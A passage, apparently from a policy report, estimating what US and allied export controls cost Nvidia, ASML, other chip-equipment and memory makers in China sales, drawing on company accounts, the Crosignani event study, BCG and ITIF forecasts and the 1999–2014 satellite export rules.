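| 2023 | $27.0bn | $5.8bn | 21.4% | – | – |
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $10.3bn | 16.9% | $12.3bn | 20.2% |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn | 13.1% | $25.0bn | 19.2% |
| 2026 | $215.9bn | – | – | $19.7bn | 9.1% |
| 2027, first half | $177.8bn | – | – | $12.4bn | 7.0% |

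On the older basis, China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in the first three years, even though sales there more than doubled in dollars. On the newer basis, the share hardly moved between fiscal 2024 and 2025, then fell by more than half the next year. The two methods differ by $7.9 billion on fiscal 2025 China sales, nearly twice the H20 write-down.

China's falling share of Nvidia's sales is weak evidence of loss because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew so fast. Sales to Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026, while sales to everyone else rose by about $91 billion. If Chinese sales had stayed at $25.0 billion, China's share would still have dropped to 11.3 percent, so growth elsewhere accounts for nearly four-fifths of the fall in share.

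Exporters can fairly argue that their sales to China would also have grown without the controls. If China had kept its 19.2 percent share of Nvidia's revenue from fiscal 2025, Nvidia would have sold $46.6 billion to Chinese customers in fiscal 2026 instead of $19.7 billion, a gap of about $27 billion. The same calculation gives another gap of about $27 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. The rate doubled because other customers, mostly American, were spending enormous sums on data centres, not because of anything in China. The method assumes that Chinese companies would have raised their spending just as fast and that Nvidia could have made enough chips for everyone.

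### A customer's headquarters and its chips

Neither method shows where the chips are. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore and $17.1 billion to China, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. Nvidia explained that many customers centralised their invoices in Singapore and that it sent almost all of those products elsewhere. Counting by headquarters avoids that problem but attributes sales to Taiwan when Taiwanese companies assemble servers for customers elsewhere. In the note in its 2026 annual report, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

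The clearest sign of the difference for China is that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies continued when its accelerator sales to China stopped. The table below uses Nvidia's two latest quarterly reports and its statements on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200.

| Quarter to | Total revenue | From customers with headquarters in China | Share | Hopper accelerators shipped to China |
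|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $44.06bn | $9.66bn | 21.9% | $4.6bn |
| 27 July 2025 | $46.74bn | $3.99bn | 8.5% | None |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.62bn | $4.55bn | 5.6% | None |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.22bn | $7.88bn | 8.2% | Under $0.9bn |

In the last of these quarters, Chinese customers spent at least $7 billion on Nvidia products other than Hopper accelerators. Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown, but some of the money would have gone on chips for games and workstations. Those can't account for all of it, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything outside data centres, including cars and robots, was only $7.2 billion. The rest was probably other data centre equipment, possibly including networking gear for use in China or newer accelerators for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad. Nvidia also counts server makers as direct customers, so a manufacturer headquartered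 in China may have bought chips for systems that it then sold to an American company.

A restriction on remote access would put some of this revenue at risk without changing the rules on exports to China. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the November 2026 rule, which requires licences in certain cases where data centres abroad supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for some chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If it cuts Nvidia's sales, the loss could be recorded under several countries, or under none of them if the buyer is headquartered elsewhere.

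A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia can't have counted many of them in its $2.4 billion of licensed sales, because counting them all would imply a price of $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Its published results don't make clear who bears the loss if the chips never reach the mainland. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace in those results, since Nvidia would have recorded them as sales to the first buyer.

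### The $50 billion market

The largest figure in the debate, about $50 billion, comes from Nvidia's management, which has used it in two ways. In May 2025 Kress, then the chief financial officer, told investors that the Chinese market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion. On the August call, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said China was a $50 billion opportunity for the company that year if it could offer competitive products, and that the opportunity might grow by about half each year. He repeated the estimate in November. Neither published a calculation.

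Nvidia's sales give some support to a figure of that order. H20 sales and blocked orders in the quarter to April 2025 came to $7.1 billion, or about $28 billion at an annual rate. The $8 billion that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter is $32 billion at an annual rate. The H20 is a deliberately weakened chip, and customers might well have spent more on better ones. The constant-share calculation above gives $46.6 billion for fiscal 2026, but that includes gaming hardware and equipment for use outside China, which Huang's estimate of the Chinese market presumably left out.

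Huang's estimate depended on Nvidia being able to sell "competitive products", meaning accelerators close to its best. It therefore assumes that Washington would lift nearly all its controls and that Beijing would let its companies buy whatever they wanted. Experience with the H20 had already contradicted the second assumption when Huang repeated the figure in November. In the quarter to October 2026, with licences for the better H200 and Beijing still limiting imports, Nvidia's sales in China ran at an annual rate of $9.6 billion, less than a fifth of the estimate. The $50 billion is best read as an upper limit on what Nvidia could have gained in 2025 if neither government had restricted sales, not as the cost of any particular control.

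Huang also said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero. Five months earlier, he had said it had fallen from 95 to 50 percent over four years. Zero was nearly right for accelerators sold in China that autumn, when H20 sales were around $50 million, but Nvidia's business with Chinese companies was still worth billions of dollars a quarter. The figure was out of date a year later, after the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales.

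Company accounts can't confirm the 95 percent share, because it depends on what rivals sold, including Chinese firms that publish little about their AI chips. Even if the figure is right, the market was much smaller then. Nvidia billed customers in China $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022, including for gaming cards, which is about as much as its H20 sales and blocked orders in a single quarter of 2025. Nvidia could therefore have earned less from almost the whole market then than it did later from half of it.

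Huang had an interest in both numbers because he was lobbying Washington to let him sell more, and a huge market lost entirely to Chinese rivals supported the argument that controls hurt the United States more than China. But Nvidia had an incentive to show investors that it could grow without China, and its forecasts included none of the disputed revenue. The two positions were consistent because one concerned sales Nvidia might have made and the other concerned sales it expected to make.

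A government deciding whether to keep a ban has to estimate how much profit exporters would gain if it ended (V in the inequality given earlier), and the estimate depends heavily on which loss it counts. If Nvidia earned its average gross margin of 75 percent on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales, it made $1.8 billion before a 25 percent US tariff on the chips. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so exporters do seem to pay such charges out of their own profit, as the earlier example assumed. Charged on the full sale price, the tariff would take up to $0.6 billion and leave Nvidia with as little as $1.2 billion, or 1.5 percent of its operating income for the quarter. On Huang's figure of $50 billion a year, the same margin without a tariff would bring in $37.5 billion, about 12 percent of operating income at the current rate. An official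 who accepted his figure would see roughly eight times as much at stake for Nvidia as one who looked only at its latest licensed sales.

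## What ASML and other equipment and memory suppliers report

Chipmaking equipment companies have kept most of their Chinese business, which boomed for several years while the controls were in place. They worry more about further restrictions than about the sales they have already lost. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's licensed accelerator sales to China brought in about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter before they stopped.

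### ASML's sales to China since 2022

ASML publishes two figures for China's share of its sales. Its quarterly results give the share of system sales, meaning sales of machines, while its annual report gives the share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades. The press often confuses the two. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes 33 percent as China's share of total sales in 2025, but that is its share of machine sales. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for that year, puts China's share of total sales at 29.1 percent.

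| Year | China's share of machine sales | China's share of total sales | Total sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 14% | – | – |
| 2023 | 29% | – | – |
| 2024 | about 41% (estimate) | 36.1% | €10.2bn |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | about 20% | €8.8–9.0bn |

The 2024 estimate comes from comparing the two shares. ASML's machine sales were €24.5 billion in 2025, according to *Financial performance* in the same annual report. China's 33 percent of that is €8.1 billion, so about €1.4 billion of ASML's €9.5 billion in sales to China came from servicing and upgrades. If China spent slightly less on those in 2024, machines for China made up about 41 percent of ASML's machine sales that year.

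China's share rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to Caixin Global. The Dutch government had announced in March that it would require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which gave Chinese chipmakers months of warning and good reason to take delivery early. The requirement took effect in September, and in October Washington tightened its own rules on models including the NXT:1980Di.

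ASML attributes the surge to its order backlog. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, it couldn't build enough machines to meet demand, and when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it filled Chinese orders that had been waiting. The backlog explains why ASML had machines to send, and the coming rules probably explain why few Chinese buyers postponed their orders.

A rush to beat a deadline should be followed by a slump, but the slump came much later than ASML expected. In July 2025 the company forecast that China would provide around 25 percent of that year's sales, which was several points too low on either measure. China's share of machine sales rose from 27 percent in the second quarter to 42 percent in the third, as The Edge Singapore reported. *ASML remains cautious about 2026* (Van Gerven, 2025) called it a "buying spree" that was now fading. Roger Dassen, ASML's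 finance chief, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. He may have been right in that the machines were going into use. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are running in Chinese factories. Sales figures can't rule out that chipmakers bought machines sooner than they needed them and are running them below capacity.

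In October 2025 ASML (2025) warned that its China sales would "decline significantly" in 2026. In January 2026 it forecast that China would account for about 20 percent of total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which implied China sales of €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion. ASML still expects a China share of about 20 percent, but it now forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. That implies China sales of about €9 billion, only about 6 percent below 2025. Most of the fall in China's share of sales, at ASML as at Nvidia, comes from faster growth elsewhere. On ASML's 2025 total sales, €9 billion would have been about 27 percent.

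ASML's sales to China in a single quarter are a poor guide to the trend. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 23 percent in the third, according to yam News' *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites the South China Morning Post. Those sales rose from about €0.9 billion to €1.9 billion. To reach €9 billion for the year, ASML would have to sell China about €3 billion of machines in the last quarter, roughly one and a half times the third-quarter figure. If China's share stays at 23 percent, sales to China for the year will be a little over €8 billion.

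### EUV, DUV and servicing

A ban on "selling machines to China" could mean very different things for ASML's accounts, depending on the machine.

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. According to IO+, the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. ASML lost that order, but it has no Chinese EUV revenue, no EUV machines there to service, and no Chinese staff or customers who depend on them. Because the ban began before any trade existed, it doesn't show up as a loss in ASML's accounts. That may be part of why ASML's public objections in October 2026 were about DUV machines.

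Barred from buying EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines. They expose a wafer several times with slightly different patterns to print finer features than a single exposure allows. The method costs more and produces more defective chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on it. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so a factory without EUV needs more DUV machines to make the same number of chips. The EUV ban probably increased ASML's DUV sales, much as the H100 ban created a market for the H20.

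Immersion DUV machines keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, while dry DUV machines print the coarser layers. ASML needs licences for certain immersion models and some other products. American rules restrict the use of one model, the NXT:1980Di, in advanced Chinese factories, but Heise's *Lithography systems* still listed it in October 2025 among the machines ASML could sell to China. ASML names two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, as its main rivals in DUV, so a Dutch ban on DUV machines would need Japanese cooperation in a way that the EUV ban does not.

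A new ban would hurt ASML's servicing business soonest. About 95 percent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and they need spare parts, software and repairs. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of all sales, at a gross margin of 51 percent, compared with 53 percent for machines. The figures in ASML (2026) and Nordqvist add up to another €8.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A ban on servicing costs a supplier years of income from machines it sold legally, rather than the one sale it loses when a government bans a new machine.

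Some of this income is already restricted. ASML reports that US rules limit the support American citizens and residents can give to advanced Chinese factories, even for equipment that isn't American. Cutting off more of it would also mean breaking contracts, and ASML could owe damages in China even if Dutch or US law required it to do so. According to IO+, under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company could be punished severely if it obeyed another country's sanctions by abandoning a contract.

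### What a wider ban would cost ASML

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allied governments to match American controls. Caixin's *【商圈】物理学家傅恪礼带领阿斯麦走向巅峰 游走光刻机地缘裂谷成最大挑战* (2026) says the bill would ban ASML from selling any immersion DUV machines to China and from providing parts, calibration and technical support for those already there. IO+ reports that the usual estimate of ASML's loss is $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue, but that as much as $9 billion of its total Chinese sales could be at risk.

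Both estimates look reasonable beside ASML's own figures. China appears to have spent €1.4 billion (about $1.6 billion) on servicing and upgrades in 2025, just above the lower estimate. At the exchange rate in the yam News report, 20 percent of 2026 sales is about $10 billion, so the higher estimate covers nearly all of ASML's business in China and is an upper limit. If the law stopped at immersion machines, ASML could still sell dry ones, although Chinese customers might buy fewer of them without the immersion machines they work alongside.

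The profit at stake is large for a company of ASML's size. At the gross margin of about 56 percent that ASML forecasts for 2026, €9 billion of sales to China would produce about €5 billion of gross profit. Research and overheads run at around €6.4 billion a year, judging by ASML's third-quarter forecast, which leaves a company-wide operating profit of about €18.5 billion. China would account for more than a quarter of that. The same calculation for Nvidia gave about 12 percent, based on Jensen Huang's $50 billion estimate of a Chinese market that Nvidia had mostly lost.

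This assumes that ASML couldn't sell the machines to anyone else. Nordqvist reports that customers' forecasts for 2027 and 2028 exceed the capacity ASML has planned, so other buyers would take some of the machines. But ASML described demand for DUV machines outside China in 2025 as weak, except for the most advanced chips. The machines that China buys to make ordinary chips are the hardest to sell elsewhere, and no other buyer can replace the income from servicing machines already in China.

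Dassen has argued publicly that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published in the state newspaper Global Times. ASML also has a financial interest in making this argument, with about €5 billion a year at stake.

### The American and Japanese equipment makers

Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, an American company whose machines inspect wafers for defects, went through much the same cycle. After the October 2022 controls, Lam told investors it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, and KLA expected to lose $600 million to $900 million.

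Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron lost sales to China's most advanced factories, but factories making older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict, bought far more equipment. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, China's share of revenue rose from around a quarter at each company to 37 percent at Applied Materials, 42 percent at Lam, 43 percent at KLA and 44 percent at Tokyo Electron. Weak demand from memory makers elsewhere accounts for some of the rise. Even so, the companies' 2022 warnings are a poor guide to how the controls affected their total sales in China, because the companies counted the customers they would lose but not the extra orders from those they kept.

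Companies later warned of smaller losses. In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that a new American rule, which extended restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, would cost it about $600 million in fiscal 2026, or about 2 percent of its annual revenue. The following month, Washington suspended the rule for a year. China as a whole still provided about 30 percent of the company's revenue. So far, each new rule has threatened only a small part of the Chinese business that these companies would lose under a complete ban.

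In October 2025 a US House committee criticised ASML and the other toolmakers for building up China's chip industry and supporting its military, and cited ASML's sales as evidence that the companies had done well despite the controls. Chip exporters can point to a collapse in their Chinese sales when they ask for relief, but equipment makers have a weaker case against a ban because their accounts show how much they have gained from gaps in the controls.

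### Samsung and SK Hynix

The two South Korean memory makers face two separate restrictions. The first, the US licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory, has cost them sales directly since December 2024. They have also lost sales indirectly, because blocked accelerators contain memory too. Nvidia had used Samsung's memory in the H20. In July 2025 Samsung reported that its quarterly operating profit had fallen by more than half, and blamed inventory write-downs and the American limits on AI chips for China. It didn't say how much of the fall came from each, so the cost of the controls can't be estimated from this figure.

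The second restriction concerns their factories in China, where Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. Those plants need American equipment to keep up with new generations of chips. In 2023 the United States gave both companies open-ended permission to bring it in. It withdrew that permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and replaced it with one-year approvals. The companies still have the factories but can't plan investments that take several years to pay off. In August 2026 yam News carried a report that both were evaluating Chinese chipmaking equipment because of the uncertainty. If they buy it, American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers will lose orders from companies in allied countries as well as from Chinese ones.

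### Who has most reason to resist further denial

The equipment makers have the most left to lose. China provides a fifth of ASML's sales and, on the latest figures given here, a larger share of sales at the other four, and nearly all of those sales are legal today. Nvidia, by contrast, already assumes in its forecasts that it will have no licensed accelerator sales in China. A wider ban on machines would threaten factories that Samsung and SK Hynix can't move, so those two companies have more reason to fight controls on equipment than controls on chips.

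If China joined an international agreement that banned sales to non-members, ASML would have few large customers left outside it. China, Taiwan and South Korea bought about 80 percent of what ASML sold in 2025, and such a ban would hardly work without Taiwan and South Korea as members. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues controls chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, even among members. If China signed it, Nvidia could expect to regain Chinese customers, while ASML would still need Washington's approval for each machine.

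## Studies that estimate what export controls cost exporters

Company accounts record what Nvidia, ASML and the other suppliers sold to China, but not what they would have sold without the controls or how much of a bad year had other causes. One group of economists has tried to isolate the effect by comparing affected companies with similar ones not subject to the controls. The chip industry and a sympathetic think tank have published forecasts of what a wider ban would cost. American satellite makers, which worked under unusually strict export rules from 1999 until 2014, provide an earlier case.

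### Suppliers whose customers went on a list

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; revised version February 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happens to American suppliers when the US government restricts sales to one of their Chinese customers. It starts with 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that US officials had placed on the Entity List or on two related lists, one for military users and one for buyers whose use of the goods officials couldn't verify. It then uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American companies that were selling to them.

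Crosignani and colleagues used an event study to measure the effect on share prices. Using share prices from 150 to 50 days before a listing, they estimated how closely each supplier's shares followed the whole market and groups of similar companies. From this they predicted the shares' return on each day around the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return, and the sum of the daily abnormal returns is the total effect. For example, if a company's shares usually rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but fall 0.8 percent on such a day, the abnormal return is −2 percent.

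Between 2010 and 2022, 250 export-control listings affected 156 suppliers, whose shares did 2.5 percent worse than predicted in the 20 days after the announcement. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and the shares showed no clear movement beforehand. The average supplier lost $857 million of market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion.

The percentage is more reliable than the dollar total. An average loss of $857 million implies an average company worth about $34 billion, so very large suppliers must account for much of the total. If their shares fell by less than 2.5 percent, the total is too high. The results vary widely, with shares beating the prediction by 2.4 percentage points or more in a quarter of cases. Investors can also take a listing as bad news about relations with China in general, which would hurt any company that sells there.

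To estimate the effect on revenue and jobs, Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to listed buyers. Officials added names in many rounds, so the paper makes a separate comparison for each round, from three years before to three years after, and leaves companies that had already lost a listed customer out of the comparison group. Relative to that group, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their workforce by 6.6 percent, and their operating profit as a share of assets by a quarter of its average level. An affected supplier could therefore still have grown, but more slowly than its peers.

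The way Crosignani and colleagues selected cases may have made their estimates larger. US officials sometimes listed a Chinese group several times as they found more of its subsidiaries. The researchers counted the first listing only if it was also the one that hurt the supplier's shares most, which removed 17 of 156 cases. They report that including all the cases gives similar but noisier results.

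Banks also became more cautious. Estimates from confidential loan records covering 71 affected companies imply that term loans fell by nearly half, and banks charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods. Credit lines didn't change significantly.

The suppliers lost more customers than the law required. Their relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end, and they formed fewer new relationships in China. The paper reports that new relationships fell by 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply a drop of about 40 percent. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that unlisted buyers would pass goods on to listed ones. The database doesn't record who ended each relationship, so some Chinese buyers may have left to protect themselves.

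Affected suppliers had about 13 percent fewer customers in total over the next three years, and they didn't find replacements in the United States or in friendly countries. *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeats this point but draws on the same study, so it adds no independent evidence.

Listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They formed 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies. Companies in allied countries that already supplied them also gained, with revenue 14 to 17 percent higher than that of similar companies. That gain is the best available measurement of undercutting. When allied governments join an American ban, their companies lose both their own sales to the forbidden buyers and the extra business the ban had brought them.

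These estimates cover bans on particular buyers, and the suppliers sold many goods besides chips. A treaty that banned AI chip exports to a whole country would block more sales, but suppliers would no longer have to guess which customers were safe to sell to.

### Forecasts of a wider ban

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020) is the best-known forecast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, commissioned it from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which took full responsibility for the analysis. BCG forecast that American companies' share of world chip sales would fall from 48 to 40 percent, mostly within two to three years, if the restrictions of the time stayed, mainly those on Huawei and other blacklisted companies. Under a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers, the share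 would fall to about 30 percent.

Lost sales to listed companies account for only $8 billion of the $36 billion loss in the milder scenario. Another $19 billion comes from unlisted Chinese companies that switch suppliers as a precaution. The model assumes that Chinese buyers would replace 50 to 100 percent of the American chips in a product line with an established foreign rival, and 30 to 40 percent if the only foreign rivals were small. It assumes no switching where American companies held more than 90 percent of the world market, as they did in graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators.

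Most of the remaining loss comes from a feedback loop in which lower revenue leads companies to spend less on research, their products get worse, and they lose more sales. Under a complete ban, this loop accounts for $25 billion of the $83 billion total. As evidence, Varas and Varadarajan cite three North American makers of telephone network equipment, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, whose combined revenue fell by 45 percent between 2000 and 2005. The companies kept spending 12 percent of revenue on research, so their research budgets shrank just as fast, and foreign rivals overtook them. But their trouble began when the dot-com boom collapsed and demand fell across the whole industry, not with a ban on sales to one country.

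The table compares the forecast with the industry's 2024 results, taken from *Decoupling Risks* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF is a non-profit US think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum.

| | 2018 | Forecast: restrictions stay | Forecast: complete ban | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% |
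| American chip companies' revenue | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn | $318bn |
| Their research spending | $40bn | $30–35bn | $16–28bn | $56bn |

Nobody can test the forecast for a complete ban, because Washington never imposed one. The milder forecast was much too pessimistic. Washington has tightened its restrictions considerably since 2020, but the American share in 2024 was ten points higher than Varas and Varadarajan predicted. They expected American companies to lose more than half of their Chinese business, then worth $49 billion, but it had grown to $77 billion by 2024.

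Several factors explain some of the gap. The dollar forecasts hold the world market at its 2018 size, so market share is the fairer comparison, though the two reports use different market data. The model also assumes that all sales to listed companies would stop, although officials can license them. Demand for AI chips has also helped American companies, whose share might have been even higher without the controls. Even with these allowances, the prediction of a quick decline was wrong. *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce fact sheet, cites the forecast for the effect on chip companies.

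ITIF's own model is simpler. The report names no sponsor. American companies supplied 50.7 percent of the $151 billion of chips that China bought in 2024, so a complete ban would cost them $77 billion in sales. They spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. Dividing the lost revenue by revenue per employee gives just over 80,000 lost jobs, and multiplying those by 5.7 gives almost 500,000 more elsewhere in the economy. Milder scenarios assume that companies lose 50, 25 or 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, and every result changes in proportion.

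The more useful part of ITIF's work concerns who would take over the lost sales. It divides them among other countries' companies according to their present shares of the world market:

| Companies from | Gain from a complete US ban |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6bn |
| European Union | $15.3bn |
| Taiwan | $14.1bn |
| Japan | $12.3bn |
| Mainland China | $9.1bn |
| Elsewhere | $5.3bn |

About four-fifths of the $77 billion in sales lost by American companies would go to companies in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the EU, which any chip coalition would want as members. ITIF assumes that Washington wouldn't use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. If those governments joined the ban, American companies would still lose $77 billion, and their allies' companies would give up their existing Chinese sales as well as the potential $62 billion gain. The split between countries is rough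 because ITIF assumes that American companies supply half of China's purchases of every type of chip, including memory, where South Korean companies dominate.

The American estimates differ widely even for the same kind of policy. For restrictions on listed companies, Varas and Varadarajan's BCG model predicts a loss of 16 percent of industry revenue, while ITIF's scenario implies 2.4 percent. Crosignani and colleagues measured 8.6 percent, but only for suppliers with a listed customer. They also found that the damage spreads to unlisted customers, which supports the mechanism in the BCG model. However, the industry's actual sales suggest that the model greatly overestimated the effect.

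### American satellites after 1999

The United States has treated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period since 1976. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's ordinary licensing system. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and investigators later alleged that two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had helped the Chinese launch company find the causes of that failure and an earlier one. Amid fears that the advice had improved China's missiles, Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) dates the change to March 1999. From then on, the State Department decided whether to license satellite exports, and a foreign buyer needed American permission to resell a satellite containing almost any American part.

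American companies' share of the world market then fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, according to official figures quoted in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS article whose title refers to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Space Review gives a fall from 83 to 50 percent, presumably on a different measure, and adds that Chinese operators switched from satellites subject to the American rules to European ones.

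Estimates of lost sales differ even more. An industry association quoted in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* put them at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. The 202 space companies surveyed for the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. According to Hoffner, that was 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 percent of its total revenue.

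Hoffner argues that the munitions rules get too much of the blame. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s bankrupted satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar, which had bought from American makers. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69 percent, its highest ever, while the rules were still in force. A French company, Alcatel Space, had advertised satellites free of restricted American parts since 2002, and American industry often cited them as proof of the damage the rules caused. US investigators later found that the best-selling model contained American parts, which suppliers had exported without the right licences. Its maker had dropped the range by 2013.

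Timing also makes the figures hard to interpret. The industry records a satellite's revenue in its launch year, usually at least three years after the order. Satellite Today (2000) reported that worldwide manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, but a rule from March 1999 can't have caused much of that drop. It could have affected satellites launched from about 2002, when the American share was low. By then the telecommunications crash was also reducing launches, so market share alone can't show how much each contributed. The recovery is stronger evidence because it shows that the rules did not cause a lasting decline, although Hoffner accepts that the share might have risen further without them.

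Before loosening the rules, Congress asked for an official review, and the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) supported much of the industry's case. The review found that ordinary communications satellites contained no technology unique to the American military, that foreign companies sold equivalent ones, and that the United States was the only space power to control all commercial satellites as munitions. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions, and only 0.3 percent were refused or returned for lack of information. The review based its case on the controls' small security benefit and didn't estimate lost sales.

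The departments recommended lighter controls for allies and continued denial for China. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go to China, and officials would refuse it by default. Congress returned the decision to the president in its defence law for fiscal 2013, and the new rules took effect in November 2014.

The satellite rules had lasted more than 15 years, partly because the 1998 law had taken away the president's power to relax them. By contrast, the agency that wrote the AI Diffusion Rule could abandon it within four months. This supports Trager and colleagues' proposal to write trade restrictions into members' own laws, but it also shows a drawback, since the satellite rules stayed in force long after officials had stopped seeing much use in them. The eventual reform eased sales to friendly countries but kept the ban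 on sales to China, which Hoffner thinks made the reform politically possible.

### Whether lost sales reduce research

American chip companies' main long-run argument is that Chinese customers pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. Neither the forecasts nor the New York Fed study measured this. BCG and ITIF both multiply lost revenue by a fixed share that they assume companies spend on research. ITIF cites BCG's estimate of a 30 percent cut in research as support for its own, but the two agree because they share this assumption. BCG's upper figure of 60 percent also assumes that companies would cut research further to protect shareholders' returns.

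Crosignani and colleagues found that capital spending didn't fall significantly even though revenue did, but they didn't look at research budgets. If research spending holds up as well, treating it as a fixed share of revenue overstates the damage. ITIF calls this method conservative because it expects companies to spend a smaller share on research when revenue falls. The drop in cash flow and term loans gives some reason to worry about smaller suppliers, which have less money of their own.

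There is little direct evidence of what export controls cost exporters. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 116 companies, about a tenth of those that answered the question, said that export controls had altered their space research spending. Hoffner's report of this answer doesn't separate increases from cuts, and some companies may have spent more to design around the rules. On chips, Andreas Schumacher examined thirty firms for CSIS in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024) and found no negative effect on innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). His study came out two years after the main controls began, too soon to show how a cancelled research project would affect later generations of chips.

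Research spending by American chip companies does seem to follow revenue, as the industry argues. It was about 17 percent of revenue in 2018 and 17.7 percent in 2024. But revenue rose by about 40 percent over those years, and research spending rose with it. Money from any customer can pay for research, so the harm to research depends on whether sales elsewhere replace those lost in China. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers didn't replace their Chinese customers, but the company accounts they used end in 2022, before most of the boom in AI data centres.

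## Whether worldwide AI demand replaces the lost sales

The boom in AI data centres has left Nvidia with more orders than it can fill. Supporters of export controls therefore argue that not selling to China costs the company almost nothing, because other customers will buy the chips. This is true only while the shortage lasts and for chips that other customers want.

### When a refused order costs nothing

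Suppose a company can make 100 chips a year and sells them for $100 each. It has orders for 120, including 20 from China. If its government bans sales to China, the company still sells all 100 chips and loses only whatever extra Chinese buyers would have paid. If they would have paid $105 per chip, the ban costs the company $5 on each of 20 chips, or $100 in all.

The table keeps the price at $100 and China's orders at 20, and lets orders from elsewhere fall.

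| Total orders | Orders outside China | Sold without a ban | Sold with a ban | Profit lost to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| 110 | 90 | 100 | 90 | $750 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | $1,500 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | $1,500 |

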